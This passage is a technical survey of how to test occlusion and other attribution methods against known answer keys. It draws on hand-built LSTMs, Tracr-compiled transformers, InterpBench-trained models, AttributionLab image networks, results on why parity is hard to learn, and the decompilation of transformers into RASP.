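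The cause is how Hao occluded letters. An LSTM receives each letter as a list of numbers, and Hao replaced these numbers with zeros. No letter is encoded as all zeros, so the task doesn't determine what a network should do with such an input. In the counter network, zeros leave every counter unchanged, as if the letter had been deleted. The automaton network replaces its state at every step with one computed from the previous state and the current letter. Given zeros, it writes nothing, so its memory becomes all zeros. The network also represents the start of a string this way, so everything before the occluded letter is lost.

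Hao found that, in these heatmaps, occlusion gives a letter a nonzero score exactly when the part of the string after it would get a different answer from the whole string. In aacb, the first a scores zero because the part after it, acb, still contains ab. The second a gets a nonzero score because the part after it, cb, contains none of the four pairs. The c and the b get nonzero scores for the same reason.

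| Letter of aacb | Relevant under the rule | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First a | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Second a | yes | 0 | positive |
| c | no | 0 | positive |
| b | yes | positive | positive |

If occlusion replaced letters with other letters instead of zeros, the same letters would change the answer in both networks. Both compute the rule on every real string, so exhaustive occlusion would flag only the b in each. Arras and colleagues had suggested that their LSTMs handled zeros badly because such inputs never occurred in training, but the problem also appears in Hao's networks, which were not trained.

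Gradient-based methods have a related weakness. In theory, they give two networks the same heatmap, but only if the networks produce the same outputs for all numerical inputs, not just those that encode letters. Hao built versions of the counter network that classified every string identically and had settings that differed by less than 0.001. Integrated gradients still gave them visibly different heatmaps.

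### When a zero closes a bracket

On the bracket network, occlusion only sometimes found the last open bracket. In `( [ [ ( [`, it missed the final `[`, which alone determines that the next closing bracket is `]`.

This follows from the weights in Hao's appendix. The network keeps the open brackets in a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top, removes the top one at each closing bracket, and bases its answer on the bracket left on top at the end. An input of zeros also removes the top bracket, almost as a closing bracket would. Occluding the final `[` therefore keeps that bracket off the stack and also removes the `(` before it. This leaves `( [ [`, for which the answer is still `]`, so the score is zero.

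A real closing bracket also stops the network from writing to the lower part of the stack, but zeros don't. A copy of the removed bracket therefore stays in memory, and a later closing bracket can bring it back to the top. In `[ ( [ ] [ ( )`, occlusion gives a positive score to the fifth bracket, which is the last one still open, but also to the third, which the fourth has already closed.

Swapping bracket types would have worked on this network. An opening bracket of the other type takes the same place on the stack, and the network doesn't check whether a closing bracket has the right type. The answer therefore changes only when the swapped bracket is the last one open.

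Of the other methods, the three that use gradients gave zero everywhere on the bracket network, because the network operates on the flat parts of its curves, where small changes to the input have no effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best and always highlighted the last open bracket when there was one, but it also gave smaller scores to other open brackets when the last open bracket wasn't the final symbol.

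### The removal test

Hao also ran a version of the removal test on the two subsequence networks. For a string that contains at least one of the four pairs, the test removes the letter with the highest score, computes a new heatmap for the shorter string and repeats this until no pair is left. The result is the share of the string removed, so a lower share is better. Removing a letter always leaves a valid string on this task. The table gives averages over 100 random strings.

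| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Slope times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random removal | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Occlusion does much better than random removal on both networks, and it is the only method that does so on the automaton network. It still falls noticeably short of the optimum. Integrated gradients beat it on the counter network, even though occlusion there scores each letter by the effect of removing it, and the test then removes letters in the same way.

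Occlusion can remove more of a string than necessary, as it does with aabbb. Removing both a's is the quickest way to destroy every ab, and it takes out 40 percent of the string. But removing one a has no effect on the counter network's score while the other remains. Removing a b lowers the score slightly, because the network counts the b's that come after an a. Occlusion chooses each removal by its immediate effect, so it removes the three b's one by one, which takes out 60 percent of the string.

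The 52.6 percent on the automaton network needs more caution because it may depend on how ties were broken. In an ideal version of that network, all the letters that occlusion flags get the same score, and the last letter is always among them. If the software breaks ties in favour of the last letter, the test removes letters one by one from the end. Saliency, slope times input and layer-wise relevance propagation give only the last letter a nonzero score on this network, which leads to the same removal order, and they ended at 96.0 percent. With different tie-breaking, the same occlusion scores could therefore have done no better than random. Which tied letter came first presumably depended on the software or on tiny rounding differences.

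The test measures how quickly removing a method's top-scoring letters leaves a string without any of the pairs, not whether the method found every relevant letter. On aacb, occlusion on the counter network removes the b and stops after 25 percent of the string. This is the best possible result, even though occlusion gave both relevant a's a score of zero. Recomputing the scores after each removal also helps occlusion with overdetermination. Once one of two interchangeable letters is gone, the other becomes necessary and gets a positive score, which a single heatmap doesn't show.

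Irrelevant letters with positive scores don't lower the test result unless they rank at the top. The test also excludes every string without a pair, and Hao ran it only on the subsequence task. It is reasonable evidence that occlusion finds letters worth removing, but it provides little information about recall or precision.

### Exact explanations and later hand-built networks

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives an exact alternative to occlusion for finite automata. Its method lists every minimal set of letters in a word that is sufficient for the decision, and every minimal change that would alter the decision. Each letter's score is the share of the minimal sufficient sets that contain it. On aacb, the b would score 1, each a ½ and the c zero, which is the pattern Hao expected.

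They also show why following the automaton's steps is a poor substitute. One of their automata accepts the word bbbbb. The first two b's lead to an accepting state, so someone tracing the steps might think they explain the result. But the third b is also sufficient, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in third place. These two sufficient sets have no letter in common, so no letter is necessary, and occlusion would give all five a score of zero. The method needs an automaton, so to use it on a trained network, someone would first have to find an automaton that matches the network.

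Hao recommended the four networks as benchmarks for other attribution methods, but no one seems to have directly replicated the experiment. The closest later evidence is from Jumelet and Zuidema, who occluded pairs of brackets in a trained classifier. They measured how highly the scores ranked each bracket's true partner, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.684 when they replaced brackets with zeros and 1.000 when they used brackets of the other type, which supports the view that zeros caused much of the trouble.

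*An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) applies formal verification to a hand-built transformer that accepts balanced bracket strings nested at most two deep. The transformer first marks every bracket as unmatched. It then cancels adjacent pairs, skips over them to cancel the pairs around them, and accepts the string if no unmatched bracket remains. The depth limit gives occlusion another way to fail. The string `((()))` is balanced but three deep, so the transformer rejects it. Flipping any single bracket would unbalance the string, and the transformer would still reject it, so every bracket gets a score of zero.

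## Transformers compiled from programs

Hao set the weights of four networks by hand, one task at a time. A compiler automates this work, so an experimenter can produce many networks that follow known rules. Much of the later research in this area uses Tracr, the compiler for the language RASP.

### RASP

A RASP program works on whole sequences and starts from two built-in ones. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The program then makes new sequences in two ways.

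Elementwise operations apply the same function at every position separately. For example, `3*indices` turns "hello" into 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. In a transformer, the feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, perform these operations.

To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares two sequences and determines, for each position, which positions to take values from. `aggregate` then averages the values at those positions. *Tracr* gives an example with the values 10, 20 and 30, in which the first position selects only itself, the second selects nothing and the third selects the first two, so the result is 10, 0, 15. Attention heads do this in a transformer, but a trained head can give every position a different weight, whereas a RASP selection either includes a position or leaves it out.

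The following program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. Each position then averages these values over itself and everything before it, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

### From source code to weights

Tracr compiles this program in six steps.

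1. It draws the program as a graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices`, passes through `is_x` and ends at `frac_prevs`.
2. It lists the values that each sequence can contain. `is_x` can only be 0 or 1, and on four letters `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. These lists are finite because the experimenter fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
3. It translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes a feed-forward block that works as a lookup table, and the selection and averaging become one attention head.
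4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate, starting with attention, but `is_x` has to come first. The first attention layer therefore does nothing, the first feed-forward layer computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`, and the last feed-forward layer again does nothing.
5. It gives each sequence its own dimensions in the residual stream, the vector at each position that all layers read from and add to. This model has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.
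6. It converts all this into the weight matrices of a standard transformer, except that the model has no layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers include.

Real attention weights can't be exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the network converts them to weights. A position that the program doesn't select then gets about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44), times the weight of a selected one. The effect of an unselected letter is therefore far too small to show up in ordinary computer arithmetic, which makes it easy to choose a threshold for occlusion scores.

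Attention weights also have to add up to 1, even when a position selects nothing. Tracr therefore puts a special token at the start of every input, and a position attends to that token when it selects nothing else.

### Deriving the answer key

The program makes it possible to work out which letters an output depends on in two stages.

The first is to trace what the program reads. To compute the last output for "xacx", the program averages `is_x` over all four positions, so it reads all four letters. For the second output, it reads only the first two. Tracing therefore rules out the last two letters for the second output, but it can't show that a letter is relevant.

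The second stage is to compute which letters can change the output. A computer can run the program on all 256 inputs of length four over the vocabulary a, b, c and x, but a short argument is enough for this program. The last output is the number of x's divided by 4, so replacing an x with another letter, or another letter with an x, changes it by 1/4. All four letters are therefore necessary on every input, and exhaustive occlusion has a recall of 1.

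A single replacement can miss some of the necessary letters. Replacing the a in "xacx" with c leaves the last output at 1/2, while replacing it with x raises the output to 3/4. Someone who tried only c would conclude that the second letter doesn't matter. On random strings, always substituting c finds a quarter of the necessary letters on average, x finds three quarters, and one random other letter finds half. Trying both x and c finds them all, much as trying both 0 and 9 does in addition.

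The trace stays the same if we add one more line to the program to check whether the fraction is greater than 1/2. But the last output on "xxxx" is now overdetermined, because any three x's are enough to keep the fraction above 1/2. All four letters are therefore relevant, but none is necessary.

A program can also read letters that have no influence. One of Tracr's examples sorts numbers and works only if no number occurs twice. If the inputs are three different numbers from 1 to 3, the sorted result is always 1, 2, 3, so no number is relevant even though the program reads every number on every input. No single replacement is legal, because it would create a duplicate. The program would then assign two numbers to the same place and leave another place empty.

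The key should come from the program, not from its name or description. *Tracr* includes a program that checks whether a string with several types of bracket is balanced. It keeps a separate running balance for each type, so it accepts `({)}`, although these brackets aren't properly nested. Replacing any one bracket upsets the balance of at least one type, so all four are necessary for the program's answer. Under the usual rule for nested brackets, the string is unbalanced and no single replacement can fix it, so none of the four is necessary. An experimenter who used the usual rule as the key would mistake the difference between the two rules for an error in occlusion.

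### Zeroing an input

A compiled model has no mask symbol unless the experimenter adds one to the vocabulary before compiling. If they do, the program determines what the symbol does. In the program above, a question mark added as the mask has the same effect as the letter c, because neither is an x.

Setting part of the network's input to zero is different, because the program doesn't cover this case and the effect depends on how the compiler stores the input. The last output for "xacx" is normally 1/2. The table shows what should happen to it under the construction that *Tracr* describes, assuming that the lookup table returns 0 when the letter is missing.

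| Replacement | Scores for x, a, c, x |
|---|---|
| The letter c | 1/4, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| The letter x | 0, −1/4, −1/4, 0 |
| Deletion | 1/6, −1/6, −1/6, 1/6 |
| Zeros for the letter only | 1/4, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| Zeros for the whole input vector | 1/6, −1/6, −1/6, 3/10 |

Zeroing only the dimensions that hold the letter has the same effect as substituting c. Zeroing the whole vector also erases the position. If the vector belongs to one of the first three letters, the attention head no longer selects it and averages over three letters instead of four. Without the a, for example, the output is 2/3. If the vector belongs to the last letter, the head can't identify the positions before it and attends equally to all five tokens, including the special one at the start, so the output is 1/5.

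On this input, zeroing the whole vector finds all four letters and so does better than substituting c or x alone, but it finds none on "aaaa". The fraction of x's in "aaaa" is 0 and stays 0 when a vector is removed from the average, although replacing any one letter with x would raise it to 1/4. Deletion fails on "aaaa" for the same reason.

### One program, two circuits

The loss of position also explains a disagreement about this model's internals. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits by ablation, and compiled models let them check the results.

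*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines the same program, which it calls X-Proportion. The input reaches the second attention layer both through the feed-forward layer that computes `is_x` and through a direct connection. The attention head uses only the position of each letter from the direct connection.

Whether the direct connection counts as part of the circuit depends on how the experimenter ablates it. Zeroing the connection destroys the positions it carries, which changes the output, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value on another input. Because the positions are the same in both inputs, the output stays the same and the connection is excluded from the circuit.

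An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, using the larger circuit as the answer key. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the smaller circuit as the key instead, all three methods scored perfectly, both on this program and on one that reverses its input. They had also changed two of the methods to test connections instead of whole components, so only the result for the third, ACDC, isolates the effect of changing the key.

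They conclude that a set of inputs alone doesn't define the best circuit, and that researchers must also name the ablation method and the measure of performance. They support this with tests on trained language models. One circuit in GPT-2 is supposed to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Measured by the original method, it recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When they ablated connections instead of components, the median recovery was well over 100 percent. None of the seven earlier studies they compare used the same combination of choices.

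Miller and colleagues are right that the phrase "the circuit" is incomplete unless the method is specified, but the compiled model shows that the disagreement is limited. Nobody disputes that the direct connection carries positions, that the computation needs them, or that they are the same for every input. Zeroing tests whether a connection carries anything the computation needs, while resampling tests whether it carries anything that differs between inputs and affects the output. The facts about the direct connection settle both tests, so anyone who knows them can predict both circuits.

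Specifying "resampling" also isn't enough, because the result depends on the other input. If both inputs have their x's in the same places, resampling the connection that carries `is_x` changes nothing either. Occlusion with a single random draw has the same weakness.

### Whether input tokens have the same problem

Individual occlusion scores depend on the replacement, as the table for "xacx" shows, but the set of necessary tokens doesn't. Its definition covers every allowed value, so once the experimenter has fixed the allowed inputs and the target, they don't need to choose a replacement.

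This works for input tokens because changing one letter normally gives another legitimate input, but changing one value inside a network usually doesn't give a legitimate internal state. Tracr lists the possible values of every internal sequence, so an experimenter could try them all, but giving the second letter the position number of the third would create a state with two letters in third position, which no input produces. The definition of a circuit would then depend on whether such states count.

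Some tasks restrict their inputs, which brings back part of the problem. The sorting program allows no duplicates, and the usual answer key for predicting closing brackets is right only if the pattern of opening and closing brackets stays fixed. In both cases, the experimenter has to specify which inputs are allowed before anyone can say which tokens are necessary. Choosing the allowed inputs is still a much smaller decision than picking an ablation method, and the task usually determines it.

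The special token at the start of the input is a close counterpart to the disputed connection. To count how many numbers are smaller than a given one, the sorting program uses an attention head that attends to those w numbers and to the special token. The head outputs 1/(1 + w), from which the next layer recovers w. The mechanism needs the special token, and zeroing would flag it because the head would then return 0, a value it never returns on a real input. But the token is the same in every input and has no allowed alternative, so it is neither necessary nor relevant under the definitions used for the answer key, and exhaustive occlusion would never flag it.

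### More realistic models

Tracr models are much tidier than trained ones because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. *Tracr* therefore recommends treating tests on them as a minimum bar for a method. Failure on such a simple model is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a real one.

The same paper tries to make the models denser by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream while all other weights stay fixed. The model for the fraction of x's works about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. The sorting model also stays almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layer outputs no longer match those of the original model. The average cosine similarity between the two models' outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, stays around 0.8. The original model stores each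 number's place in the sorted list using one dimension per place, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

The program no longer describes the compressed model's internal workings exactly, which makes explanations of those workings harder to test. But the answer key for input tokens depends only on which input gives which output, so it still holds wherever the compressed model gives the right answer on both the original and the changed inputs.

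In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new transformers to follow compiled ones. Their collection has 85 models based on Tracr programs and one based on the circuit for completing sentences with names. Of the programs, 59 come from TracrBench (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a set of RASP programs with sample inputs and outputs.

The researchers train the new model to meet three requirements. It must give the same outputs as the compiled model on ordinary inputs. Its outputs must also match when the researchers run both models on one input but replace a component's activity with its activity on a second input. Finally, making this swap in a component that has no counterpart in the compiled model must leave the output unchanged. Without this last requirement, a model could meet the first two while components outside the intended circuit helped compute its output.

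The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models they studied most closely until both kinds of swap test succeeded every time on the validation data. But the models behave less predictably under other interventions. One of them computes the fraction of opening brackets minus the fraction of closing brackets. Swapping components outside its circuit had almost no effect, but zeroing a typical one of those components changed the output by at least 0.05 in 75 percent of cases.

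Removing many components at once can also cause problems. In the trained model for the fraction of x's, the researchers replaced all components outside the circuit with their average activity. None of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84 percent stayed within 0.25, which is a large error for a fraction. They note that such a drastic change can put any network into an unfamiliar state. In later models, they swapped about half of the outside components together during training to stop some from acting as backups for others.

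The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation for tests of token occlusion. Many of the programs treat each position separately, for example by doubling each number or checking whether it is prime. Each output has only one token that could be relevant, so exhaustive occlusion can't fail. A more useful program in the collection checks whether all the numbers in a list are multiples of 2. If two or more are odd, replacing any single number doesn't change the answer.

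Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to add 30 more models based on TracrBench programs, using the same kind of training. They reloaded each trained model and checked it against the original program on new inputs. Of the 30, 21 failed this check and one program didn't compile within the time limit, which left 8. They also dropped 48 of the existing models because their circuits were the same as those of 8 others, and one more because its published version was defective.

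InterpBench had already taken 59 programs from TracrBench, so the 30 candidates may have been harder than average. Even so, the failures show that training a transformer to imitate a program doesn't always work. Without the check, Tan and colleagues would have given the 21 models answer keys that don't describe them.

### Newer compilers

Several compilers from 2026 remove some of Tracr's restrictions. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) notes that Tracr assumes features that many current language models lack, such as bias terms in the feed-forward layers and a residual stream without normalisation. Its compiler writes exact circuits into the weights of an already trained language model, so occlusion could be tested on a known rule inside a realistic network. However, the compiler has to allow for the way such models split numbers into tokens. One token may hold several digits, and exhaustive occlusion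 would then need many more runs.

Other compilers start from Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can in principle run any program. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) converts them into transformers or recurrent networks without training. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does the same for transformers that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and checks the construction on randomly generated machines. As with left-to-right addition, an experimenter who occludes an input token must decide whether to keep the steps already written. If they stay, the answer may not change even though it depends on the token, because the model can work out the answer from the old steps.

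A compiled model doesn't always have a simple known rule to check explanations against. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) uses a trained language model as the program. Even if the compiler copies that model perfectly, nobody has a rule for which input tokens its answers should depend on.

Language models can now also write network weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading models designed rule-based strategies for games and turned them into small networks, one of which uses 815 of its 20,486 weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues had Claude models write transformers, without training them, for 13 tasks such as addition, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor. In all 26 of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote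 a transformer that got all 2,000 new test examples right. The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters.

Mehta and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee a correct output on every input. A network that is wrong on 0.15 percent of inputs would still pass a test of 2,000 random examples about 5 percent of the time. A compiler like Tracr gives stronger assurance because it builds the network from the program by fixed steps. But the networks written by language models are small enough that an experimenter could check many of them on far more inputs.

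### An experiment that is still missing

No one appears to have published occlusion scores for the input tokens of a compiled transformer. *Tracr* suggests testing gradient-based attribution, among other methods, on compiled models, but the tests so far have concerned internal components and connections.

One reason may be that part of the result is known in advance. If a compiled model computes its program correctly, the rule determines the recall of exhaustive occlusion, as the table shows for five rules.

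| Rule | Inputs | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's, last output | All strings of four letters | 1 |
| Whether the letter pair ending at each position is ab | All strings of one to four a's and b's | 0.75 |
| Whether more than half the letters are x | All strings of four a's and x's | 0.63 |
| Whether all numbers are multiples of 2 | Four numbers, odd and even equally likely | 0.31 |
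| Whether ten numbers include each of 1 to 10 once | All sequences of ten such numbers | 0.02 |

The last rule comes from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026). A random sequence usually contains several repeated numbers, and changing one number can't remove all the repeats. Occlusion finds the relevant tokens only when each number occurs once or when exactly one number is missing. Together, these cases make up about 1.7 percent of sequences.

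The rule alone isn't enough to predict how occlusion behaves with replacements that the program doesn't cover. The best way to find out would be to compile two different programs for the same rule and compare their scores. Any difference would have to come from the replacement, since the correct outputs are identical.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) provides a suitable pair of Tracr programs, which both detect an a followed directly by a b but use different mechanisms. The programs gave identical outputs at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of one to four a's and b's. Flipping any letters in one of these strings gives another of the 30, so the existing runs contain every single-letter change that exhaustive occlusion needs, as well as enough multi-letter changes to work out the relevant tokens.

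The experimenter would then zero the letter, zero the whole input vector, delete the letter or stop other positions from attending to it, and compare the scores with the key for each output position. If each output marks whether the pair ending at that position is ab, 68 positions have a pair to check. Flipping should find every relevant letter at 51 of them and none at the other 17, where the pair is ba and both letters would have to change. Deletion should give the same scores for both programs, because it leaves another valid string. Either kind of zeroing, or blocking attention, could give different scores for the two programs, as zeroing did for Hao's two networks for finding letter pairs.

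A larger version of this test could use the transformers from Sun and Toneva, who wrote six programs for the rule about ten numbers, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. They then used InterpBench's technique to make 100 trained variants of each program. All 600 variants are at least 96 percent accurate, but they can still make errors, so the experimenter would have to check each variant's answers on the original sequence and the changed ones before blaming occlusion for a wrong score.

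## Trained models that may not follow the rule

A compiled transformer computes its program by construction. A trained one comes with no such guarantee, so anyone who judges occlusion on a trained model by the rule is relying on an argument:

1. The rule fixes which tokens the correct answer depends on.
2. The model answers correctly.
3. So the model's answer depends on those tokens.

The second premise is the weak point, because "answers correctly" can mean two things. If the model is right on every allowed input, it computes the same function as the rule on those inputs, and the conclusion follows. If it is only right on a test set, the conclusion can be false. Suppose the task is AND on two bits, but the two bits agree in every example. A model that reads only the first bit then gets every example right. On input 11, both bits are necessary under the rule. Flipping the second bit gives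 10, which never occurs in the data, and the model still answers 1. Occlusion therefore gives the second bit a score of zero, which is correct for the model but wrong according to the key.

Exhaustive occlusion matches the key only if the model is right on the original input and on every input with one token changed. High accuracy may not be enough, because flipping one bit of a uniformly random string gives another uniformly random string. A model that is 99 percent accurate on strings of 100 bits therefore gets, on average, one of the 100 flips wrong. At 99.9 percent accuracy, at least about 90 percent of strings have no error on the original or any of its flips. This check covers only the necessary tokens, since relevant tokens also depend on what the model does when several tokens change at once.

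A model that is correct on every allowed input can still give any output when the input contains a mask symbol or a vector of zeros. Hao showed this with two networks for letter pairs.

With allowed replacements, though, exhaustive occlusion flags exactly the model's own necessary tokens. The proof holds for any function, including a faulty one, so a disagreement with the key means that the model has departed from the rule. On short inputs, the experimenter can avoid the problem. Ten bits allow only 1,024 strings, so the experimenter can record the model's answer to each one and work out its necessary and relevant tokens from that table.

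### Designing the network as well as the data

*AttributionLab* gives an example of the argument failing in practice. It describes an image network trained on artificial pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both mattered by design. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training data but used only the objects at the edge. The paper connects this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models are equally accurate but use different information.

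They therefore set the weights by hand as well as designing the data. In their main test, an image contains patches of several colours on a fixed background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. The first part of the network detects each target colour, and the next part counts its pixels. Every patch pixel matters equally. The network is convolutional, not a transformer, but it is not toy-sized, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters.

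The pass mark for the test was 0.5 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Occlusion passed when it replaced pixels with the true background colour, whose red, green and blue values are all 20. It failed when the replacement colour was slightly wrong, and most of the loss was in precision. Integrated gradients behaved the same way. Its wrong colour was black, which differs from the background by 20 in each channel on a scale of 0 to 255.

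The failure with black replacements presumably comes from an optional mode of the network that imitates how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. In this mode, a pixel with a colour outside the design activates extra channels, which feed into the counts through random connections. Covering an irrelevant background pixel with an unfamiliar colour would then change the output. A network that only counted target colours would ignore black just as it ignores the background, so a black replacement should be harmless.

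The paper also uses this mode to examine common tests for comparing attribution methods. It ranks the methods by their agreement with the true answer and then by three tests that change pixels and measure the effect on the output. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order.

| Test | Without the reaction to unfamiliar colours | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
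| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N checks whether the scores of a group of pixels add up to the effect of removing the group. With the reaction switched on, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. The insertion test was a poor guide even without unfamiliar colours. These results evaluate the tests, not occlusion itself.

### Why parity is hard to learn

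Flipping finds every relevant bit in a model that computes parity, because changing any one of them changes the output. Trained transformers often fail to compute parity because of this same sensitivity.

Attention averages over positions. If a head averages 100 bits equally, flipping one of them moves the average by only 0.01, yet parity requires opposite answers for averages of 0.50 and 0.51. Later parts of the network have to amplify this small difference. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by its own spread, which enlarges small differences when the spread is very small. But it then also amplifies the effects of small changes in the weights.

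*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* turns this into a theorem. The theorem concerns the average squared change in a model's output, coded as 1 or −1, when small random amounts are added to all its weights. For a wide enough transformer that computes parity, this average is at least about 1 on long enough inputs, however small the random amounts are. A model that always output 0 would also have an average squared difference of 1 from parity. Solutions for parity therefore lie in very steep, narrow valleys of the training loss, which training can easily miss.

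The theorem is about the limit of very long inputs, and transformers can learn parity on short ones. The same paper reports on transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits. It excludes the runs that didn't converge, but some did converge on parity, including 39 at length 25. In those runs, the loss dropped suddenly and the steepness rose at the same moment.

In another of its experiments, which is more relevant to occlusion, the researchers took random functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and let the trained models label the rest. The resulting functions had a lower average sensitivity than the originals. Flip occlusion on such a model will therefore flag fewer bits, on average, than it would if the model followed the rule.

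### What different depths can compute

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* shows why one layer is never enough to compute parity. In a one-layer transformer, each attention head's output at the last position is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the bits, because each bit adds one term to each. Whatever the rest of the layer does, its decision depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree. A theorem by Daniel Kane therefore limits the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer on n bits to at most √n times a power of log n, while the average sensitivity of parity is n.

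As strings get longer, flip occlusion on a one-layer model must therefore flag a shrinking share of the bits, whatever data the model was trained on. A majority vote, which one layer can compute, comes close to the limit, with an average sensitivity of about 8 on 101 bits.

Two layers are enough in principle, but the known two-layer constructions need unrealistic features, such as attention that picks out a single position exactly. The paper's own four-layer construction uses ordinary attention and no layer normalisation. Its main idea is to point attention at the position whose number equals the count of 1s, then read off whether that position is even or odd. For 10110, which has three 1s, attention would go to position 3, so the answer is "odd". Flipping any of the five bits changes the answer, but someone who took attention as the explanation might conclude that the third bit mattered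 most.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* examines how much of the space of possible weights they occupy. If a transformer with L layers and vectors of dimension D has randomly drawn weights, then with probability 1, for all large enough N, there are at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length N on which flipping any one bit leaves its answer unchanged. With four layers and 256 dimensions, that is roughly N^27 strings. A random function has one such string on average, and parity has none. A transformer with random weights therefore almost surely fails to compute parity on long enough inputs.

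The result is less decisive than it sounds because it also applies to copying the first bit, where every string also has a flip that changes the answer. Random weights must therefore eventually fail at that task too. Yet all the models the researchers trained to copy the first bit of 100-bit strings learned to do so perfectly, as did those trained on majority, while the models trained on parity at the same length failed. That experiment is better evidence against using long parity strings, though each training set had only 10,000 examples, and a different training procedure might do better.

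Parity is still usable if the strings are short. There are about a million 20-bit strings, few enough to run a small trained model on all of them and confirm that it makes no mistakes.

Writing out intermediate steps also helps. If a model writes down the parity so far after each bit, each step depends only on the new bit and the previous result. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, solutions of this kind stayed flat even at lengths around 300. But if the experimenter keeps the old steps and explains only the last one, occlusion misses the early bits, as it does with compiled models that write out their steps.

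### Turning a trained transformer back into a program

A more ambitious check is to find out which algorithm the model has learned. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do the reverse of Tracr by rewriting an ordinary trained transformer as a program in a version of RASP. If the layer normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the model.

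This first program is usually too long to read. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then remove every part that barely affects the output and try to replace learned tables with simple operations, such as "select the previous position". The program for the most frequent letter shrinks to three lines, which count the letters and choose the most common one. The researchers count the method as successful if the short program gives the same answers as the model on at least 90 percent of inputs.

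Small models were trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. Success depended largely on whether a model still worked on the longer inputs.

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Didn't work on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

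A failure to decompile doesn't prove that a model breaks the rule. The method failed in five of the languages even though the model handled longer inputs correctly. One of these was the language of brackets nested at most three deep, where the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work. The method succeeded for depths of 2, 4 and 12.

The program for depth 4 shows how a model can be correct on all valid inputs without having the rule's dependencies. The task is again to mark which tokens may come next. The program counts the opening and closing brackets so far and allows the string to end when the two counts are equal. This is correct for every valid beginning because closing brackets never outnumber opening ones in a valid beginning.

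Now take `()((`, which can't end yet, and flip one bracket at a time.

| Flipped position | Result | May end, by the program | Balanced, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `))((` | yes | no |
| 2 | `((((` | no | no |
| 3 | `())(` | yes | no |
| 4 | `()()` | yes | yes |

Occlusion on the program flags positions 1, 3 and 4, although only position 4 matters under the rule for balanced strings. It flags positions 1 and 3 because of strings that no valid input begins with. The trained model may behave differently from the program on those strings, because Huang and colleagues trained it and compared it with the program only on valid ones. Neither the model's accuracy nor its agreement with the program therefore shows what occlusion would return on the trained model.

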